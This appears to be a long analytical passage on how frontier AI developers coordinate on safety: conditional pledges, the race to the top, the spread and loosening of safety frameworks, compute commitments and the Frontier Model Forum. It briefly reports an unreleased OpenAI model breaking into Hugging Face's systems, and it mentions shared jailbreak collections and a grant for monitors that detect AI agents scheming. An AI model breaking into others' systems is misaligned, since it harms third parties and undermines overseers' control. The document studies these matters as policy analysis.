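The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, but 25% is not a useful target for campaigners who want to change AI developers. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect the figure to be universal. Their subjects earned the same whichever name they matched on, whereas a safety practice can be costly even when every developer adopts it. The subjects also had equal influence and met at random, while developers are unequal and watch particular rivals closely. There are also so few developers that it surely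 matters which ones make up the 25%. The confederates never gave up, but a developer that was losing money might. The result is probably a better guide to opinion among thousands of AI researchers, for example about what a respectable company ought to publish.

### Promising to move together

Developers could also get past a gap without outside help by making a conditional pledge, or assurance contract, which binds each signer only if enough others sign too. With B's threshold at 2, A, B and C could each promise to adopt the practice if the other two do. B and C would then each have the two other adopters they require, and D and the rest would follow. A pledge between A and B alone would fail because B would have only one other adopter. A pledge that required all ten signatures would suit everyone, but any one developer could block it by refusing to sign.

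Nobody who signs such a pledge risks having to honor it when too few others sign. But the signatories still have to keep their word, and in a prisoner's dilemma that would take inspectors and penalties.

A developer could start by saying what it would do if everyone else agreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party, and presumes Amodei would still oppose it. But other developers would learn from his answer whether he is waiting for them or would refuse in any case.

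OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses without making this conditional on rivals doing the same. These losses measure how well a model predicts text, and developers normally guard them closely. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an essay by a former Anthropic employee, calls this an olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would reciprocate. But Zarkesh adds that OpenAI might expect a speed limit based on perplexity to favour it.

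Even willing developers may wait if they are unsure about each other. Suppose two firms in a stag hunt would both like to be careful, and a consultant privately tells each of them about the other. Firm A now knows that B is willing, but not whether B has heard the same about A, so A may still expect B to go fast in case A does. An announcement in front of both firms would remove that doubt by making their willingness common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Granovetter describes a related problem in villages where people who have taken up family planning keep it secret, so neighbours who would follow never learn that enough others have gone first.

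John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave common knowledge as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which AI company staff asked for tools to slow AI development deliberately. Each signatory can see who else is worried, and knows that the others can see it too. A public statement can correct mistaken beliefs about who is worried, but it can't persuade a company that really prefers to go fast.

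### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread good practices. By a "race to the top," he means that a company can show that a responsible practice is workable and attract people who value it, which gives rivals a reason to copy it. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei's main example is hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, X, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) recounts a similar story he told at a conference in 2024. In that version, the new hire writes a document listing the reasons, and after about five of these the other company is sick of hearing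 them and soon has a team doing the same thing.

If this is right, X can spread without a long chain of adopters. A company that keeps losing good candidates over X has a reason to adopt it even if only Anthropic has done so. Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The argument is plausible, but Amodei's account is weak evidence for it. He does not name the practices, the recruits or the rivals, and he is describing his own strategy. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That could still do some good if a rival adopted a useful practice as a result, but it might drop the practice if hiring did not improve.

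In at least one public case, a rival followed Anthropic quickly. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said OpenAI would do so too. Altman was responding to a public proposal, however, not to complaints from recruits. He also said that slowing AI development had already been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI, so the company may have needed little persuasion. Mowshowitz calls both commitments excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. A practice may therefore weaken as it spreads, or even at the company that began it.

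When several companies adopt the same practice, they may be responding to a shared outside pressure rather than to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach applies this point to safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's rivals have similar frameworks, but pressure from regulators could explain the similarity just as well as Anthropic's example.

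### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that although a leading company can push others harder to improve, its lead also accelerates the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not ahead.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He regards Anthropic's practices as "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify a faster race to superintelligence, especially if Anthropic could spread them while in second place.

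Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024 and left in 2026, partly over doubts that the company was making the world better. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the AI race by pushing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and helping Chinese developers, who train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Zarkesh also argues that if Anthropic's reason to stay ahead is that nobody else can be trusted to lead, its staff have a motive to keep distrusting competitors. Such distrust can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, where cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too.

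Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Even Zarkesh gives the company a lot of credit for delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for the sake of safety. They do not show whether Anthropic has made the industry safer, because nobody can observe what its rivals would have done without it. Most of the formal models suggest that an additional competitor makes the race more dangerous, so the race to the top would have to reduce the danger by more than Anthropic's entry increased it. Amodei has not shown that it does, though he may be right.

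### Why researchers choose one company over another

The hiring mechanism depends on researchers caring about safety when they choose a job, as many people assume they do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), for instance, suggests that a reputation for safety will "probably" help a company attract talent, but the surveys it cites measured concern about AI risks, not how researchers choose employers.

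Anthropic hires and retains staff well. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to compare AI companies and found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic also kept 80% of its employees for at least two years, against 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. More recently, the firm Zeki Data tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such staff for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

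Neither source gives safety as a reason, though it may explain some of this. SignalFire credits Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gives researchers, and engineers' fondness for its model, Claude. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues had left because of low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, large cash offers, and the prospect of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which was recruiting aggressively with cash offers.

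Money is a rival explanation that is especially hard to rule out. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, according to Fore. Even for people who joined in late 2025, shares had risen fivefold in value by August, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026). By then Amodei was worried that new recruits were coming for the pay and not the mission. A recruit who came for the shares may still tell OpenAI that the reason was safety, because that seems more polite.

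Some researchers care enough about safety to leave their jobs. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly because of such concerns, and Sharma reports that Jacob Coxon, a scientist there, resigned after warning that the company and its competitors might lose control of what they were building. Safety concerns can therefore lead people to leave Anthropic as well as to join it.

The mechanism also does not require most researchers to choose an employer on safety grounds. According to Amodei, about five candidates are enough to get a rival's attention, too few to show up in data on thousands of job moves. Better evidence would come from asking people with offers from two companies to rank their reasons anonymously, then checking whether the company they turned down changed its practices.

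## The spread and loosening of written safety frameworks

Safety frameworks spread from one company to twelve in just over two years. Over the same period, several developers adopted terms that let them do less if their rivals did less, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of the original policy.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, and in September it added eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. According to the White House's list, the second group agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The list includes no level of danger at which a company would have to hold a model back, and no penalty for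 breaking a promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, added the missing trigger by requiring stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic would pause development if it could not introduce them in time, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. That paper is by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), a research nonprofit in London. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed policies of this kind. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind became the third developer with a framework in May 2024.

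That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Inflection AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. So after 19 months, eight of the 20 signatories had not done what they promised.

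Governments then made part of the practice compulsory. Anthropic (2026) points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which call for frontier developers to write and publish a framework. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. However, a developer can meet a duty to publish a framework even if the framework is lax or has been loosened.

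Anthropic says that its policy encouraged the others, as a race to the top would predict. Dubach objected that pressure from regulators could explain the similarity just as well. Some of the copying is documented, though. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how it chose which dangers to track. Meta had published that framework only two months earlier, so companies that started early also learned from those that started later. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, which looks more like a response to the promise companies made there than to Anthropic's example. That example probably explains the content of the frameworks better than it explains why so many companies wrote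 one.

### What a framework commits a developer to

Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biological weapons, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is judged against what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

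Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, for example of whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work or order materials online. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs slower checks, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, OpenAI must guard it against theft and cannot release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

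Another level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen or could make a biological threat without human help. At that level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic first applied its own stricter safeguards against such weapons in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better classifiers and that the cost was reasonable. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence that a framework can change what a developer does.

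Eight days before it activated these safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's reason, given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own standard can adjust it just before it has to meet it.

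### When a rival has weaker safeguards

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 frameworks that existed in October 2025: METR's 12 and one from Shanghai AI Lab. At least six contained wording that made a developer's precautions depend, explicitly or implicitly, on other companies' models.

| Developer and date | How other companies' models count |
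|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. It must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
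| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its own safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
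| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, stay stricter than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may lower security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security |

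OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first frameworks had no clause allowing the companies to loosen their commitments. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and within six months the other five companies had similar ones. These clauses spread faster than the frameworks themselves had, though there is no evidence that the companies copied them from each other.

OpenAI's version has the most conditions. Its threshold also stays fixed because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, so OpenAI would have to announce any lowering of its safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use thresholds that compare a new model with what is already available. As rivals release more dangerous models, a new model adds less to what is available, so it may never cross the threshold and the company may have no change in safeguards to announce.

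The clause is reasonable for a single firm. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, a terrorist whom a careful developer turns away can use the rival's model instead. The careful developer's filters then cost money, annoy legitimate biologists and prevent very little. Polborn's earlier model describes this situation, in which the risk depends only on the most reckless player.

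Williams and colleagues show that this argument works only if the terrorist knows that the weaker model exists, can switch to it easily and gains nothing from using both models together. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, whatever a rival's chatbot does.

The argument that a developer adds little risk by dropping its safeguards after a rival has done so is weakest for models that might escape human control, because each unsafe model adds a danger of its own. Suppose five developers each run a model with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, or 1% without safeguards. The total starts at about 1% and rises to 1.8% when one developer drops its safeguards. A second developer can then point to the first and call its own extra 0.8 points small. The other three can make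 the same argument, which seems equally defensible each time. Once all five have dropped their safeguards, the total is about 5%, though nobody decided to accept a fivefold increase in risk.

The collapse could also be sudden. In the threshold model, the clause lets a developer abandon a practice once a single rival lacks it. If all ten developers in the earlier example had such a clause, any one of them could start a general retreat by dropping the practice, whereas without it only the pioneer could. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival would slow the retreat but not stop it, because OpenAI would need to be only slightly stricter and could cut again if the rival did.

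A developer may also misjudge its rival. It has to assess how capable the rival's model is, which can be hard even for its own models. Anthropic, for example, could not say for certain whether its Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. The developer also has to assess the rival's safeguards, some of which are probably secret. An error in either judgement can favour loosening, and a company under commercial pressure has little reason to look for such errors.

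The law may discourage companies from using the clause. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and then removes it because a competitor has none will find it hard to claim it could not foresee the harm. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some places would hold all five owners liable. The EU's code of practice is less help, because it seems to let developers compare themselves with openly available models when they decide how well to protect a model from theft. It is unclear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

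### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had already relaxed its policy in smaller ways. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to test often instead of thoroughly. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves.

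The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Until then Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it could not. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the industry-wide measures alone.

Anthropic says it dropped its promise to pause because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense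 "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would become a disadvantage.

Anthropic also describes two practical failures. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

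The other failure concerned the safeguards for future models. Anthropic thought that no company could provide some of these alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

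In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. If it justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers already create, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These requirements are a stronger check than the old clause.

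Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
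| It has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that case | To match their level of safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise resembles a conditional pledge that takes effect only when every relevant competitor is careful. If all developers made the same promise, they might keep each other careful once they all were, but none would have to become careful first. None of the three promises in the table requires Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the formal models. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not promise to.

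The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the rewrite. Its writer would have argued for a far less ambitious policy at the start if changing it was going to be this hard. The writer wants people to judge each revision on its merits instead of treating change itself as suspect, because companies will promise less and hide their mistakes if every correction looks like a betrayal.

This is a good defence of revising a plan, but the original policy was also a promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind. In an assurance game, a policy that a developer can rewrite under pressure gives its rivals little reason to hold back. They may now assume that any developer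 will revise a demanding commitment before having to keep it. Anthropic's best reply is that it probably would not have kept the old promise in a close race anyway, and that admitting this in advance was more honest than finding an excuse later.

Some later revisions tightened parts of the frameworks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July the company adopted a rule that it must disclose when it removes material from the public versions, as it had already done in its previous report. But it also stopped showing the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now guarantees only that at least 200 employees can see them. Google DeepMind raised its security standard against misuse in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that update as an improvement overall, but finds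 that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Who decides whether a developer has complied

In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A different unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

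OpenAI therefore accepted a real loss of time and computing power when a model approached a threshold. It is less clear how much this was due to the framework, because a company whose model had just broken into another firm would have been under pressure to act anyway. OpenAI says that the new rules are tougher and that the breach was not the only reason for them. But the developer again decided what its own threshold required, and it rewrote the rules while a model was close to the limit. Who does this work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

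The newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that no independent body exists to resolve disputes about frameworks before a release. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the article asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

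The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, independently grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The index covers a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and controls, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the summer 2025 grades for existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got a D, with a score of 1.0, and Google DeepMind got a D−, with 0.77. The rest failed: OpenAI scored 0.67, Meta 0.33, xAI 0.23, and Zhipu AI and DeepSeek zero.

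The three companies with the highest scores, which were still poor, were also the first three to publish frameworks. This may only mean that companies more interested in safety do more safety work of every kind. The grades also don't measure whether a company kept to its own framework. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of that about once a year, but the review will cover whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

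### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties decades earlier. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as having a programme to reduce waste, but did not specify how much waste to eliminate. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

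King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American law required factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

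Firms that polluted more than was typical for their industry were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a test in which the effect of membership can be estimated only from firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

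The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members reduced theirs faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention towards companies outside it. Membership was a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless firms look alike.

AI frameworks have the same weakness. They mostly describe procedures, and each developer sets its own thresholds and judges its own results, so a published framework is weak evidence that a company is careful. A similar failure could also go unnoticed for longer in AI. The chemical study relied on emissions data that companies had to report by law, but nobody has comparable figures for how much catastrophic risk each AI developer creates.

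Like Askell and colleagues, King and Lenox suspect that INPO, the nuclear inspectorate, did better because it had a regulator behind it. INPO twice passed its assessments of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not belong to the industry. Responsible Care later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to a defender quoted in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

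Frontier developers are few, as nuclear operators were, which should make them easier to supervise. Evaluators embedded at a developer could provide informed outside scrutiny, but a developer that invites them in can also ask them to leave, and they could not impose penalties without a regulator's backing.

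## Promised computing power and shared funds for safety research

Safety frameworks mostly let each developer decide how much to spend on safety research. A promise to spend a stated amount should be easier to check, but outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping the best-known one, which it made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

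The promise was smaller than it sounds. It covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it bought later. It also did not explain how OpenAI would spread the amount over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the first two readings would give safety these shares of the company's total:

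| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The team apparently got much less than it expected. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received close to 20%, however the promise was interpreted. It received an ordinary allocation from a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Most of these people said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. By the time Kahn's article appeared in May 2024, both leaders of the team had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. According to a later summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team's share was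 around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from the office of Senator Brian Schatz, US senators asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment. OpenAI replied that it would continue to do so, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote in a post that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

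In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which gives this reading some support. But OpenAI promised the computing power for controlling superintelligent AI, and described the new team's work as an addition to what it was already doing to make ChatGPT and similar models safe. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep much of its promise by doing what it would have done anyway. Altman's post also left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was.

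Read literally, the promise gives OpenAI until July 2027 to deliver the computing power. Even then, a breach would be hard to prove because the promise specified no yearly amount, counting method or outside auditor. For the same reason, it probably did little to reassure rivals, which a promise has to do in an assurance game.

### What developers spend now

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things that developers could report, including how they divide their computing power. The most informative recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work.

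News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives it as the share of AI-led research that was about safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work for any purpose.

Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic cares less about safety. The 6% is a share of one week's research computing in 2026, while the 20% is a share of OpenAI's 2023 stock of computing power, spread over four years. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as many chips as training a frontier model.

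Staff numbers avoid that problem but have others. Kahn's figure of about 25 people covers only the Superalignment team and leaves out everyone at OpenAI who worked on misuse or the safety of existing products.

Some outsiders have counted publications instead. *How much of AI labs research is safety* collects 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to judge from each title whether the work concerns safety. Anyone can repeat this count, but it gives a short post the same weight as a year's project. It may also make developers look more devoted to safety than they are, because companies have commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their best work on capabilities secret.

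### What counts as safety work

Anthropic called its 6% figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer and easier to sell.

A hypothetical developer shows how much such choices matter. It uses 100 units of computing power for research, with 6 going to work done mainly for safety, 10 to work that serves safety and capability equally, and 84 to capability. It uses another 100 units to run its models for customers, and 10 of those go to the filters and monitors that catch dangerous requests.

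| What counts as safety | Share of research computing | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| Work done mainly for safety | 6% | 3% |
| The above, plus work that serves both purposes | 16% | 8% |
| The above, plus filters and monitors | Not applicable | 13% |

The developer could truthfully report any figure from 3% to 16%. The filters and monitors are also a significant item, as the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring showed in August 2026.

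Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to track these measurements. The evaluators could check how many chips a project used, but someone would still have to decide which projects count as safety. Anthropic wants other developers to publish similar figures, but concedes that there is no standard method for this, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Until developers agree on one, each developer's figures are more useful for tracking its own changes over time than for comparing it with its rivals.

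### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also pay for some safety work together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six have seats on the board. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company joining must promise at least three years of financial support and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, though not that they ever have.

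In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It says the exchange helped firms improve their safety but gives no examples. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

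The members have also begun to agree on how serious a given weakness is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Without a common scale, one company might rush to fix a jailbreak that another would ignore. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar scores. It is taking public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

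Even fierce rivals would be expected to cooperate this way, because a firm gives up very little by warning the others about a jailbreak, and a scandal at one company could damage them all. Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive because it may also reveal how far a rival has progressed. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that knowledge can make a decisive race more dangerous.

### A $12 million fund

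The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research, together with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund's size at $12 million. The report does not break down the contributions, so the companies may have paid much less than that.

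The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. That leaves less than $3 million, which the Forum intends to spend on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. The Forum's board includes companies whose models the grantees may test.

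SecureBio, a biosecurity group, used grant money to build a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Other researchers and regulators can use the test too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from more than 100 proposals, including one by Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

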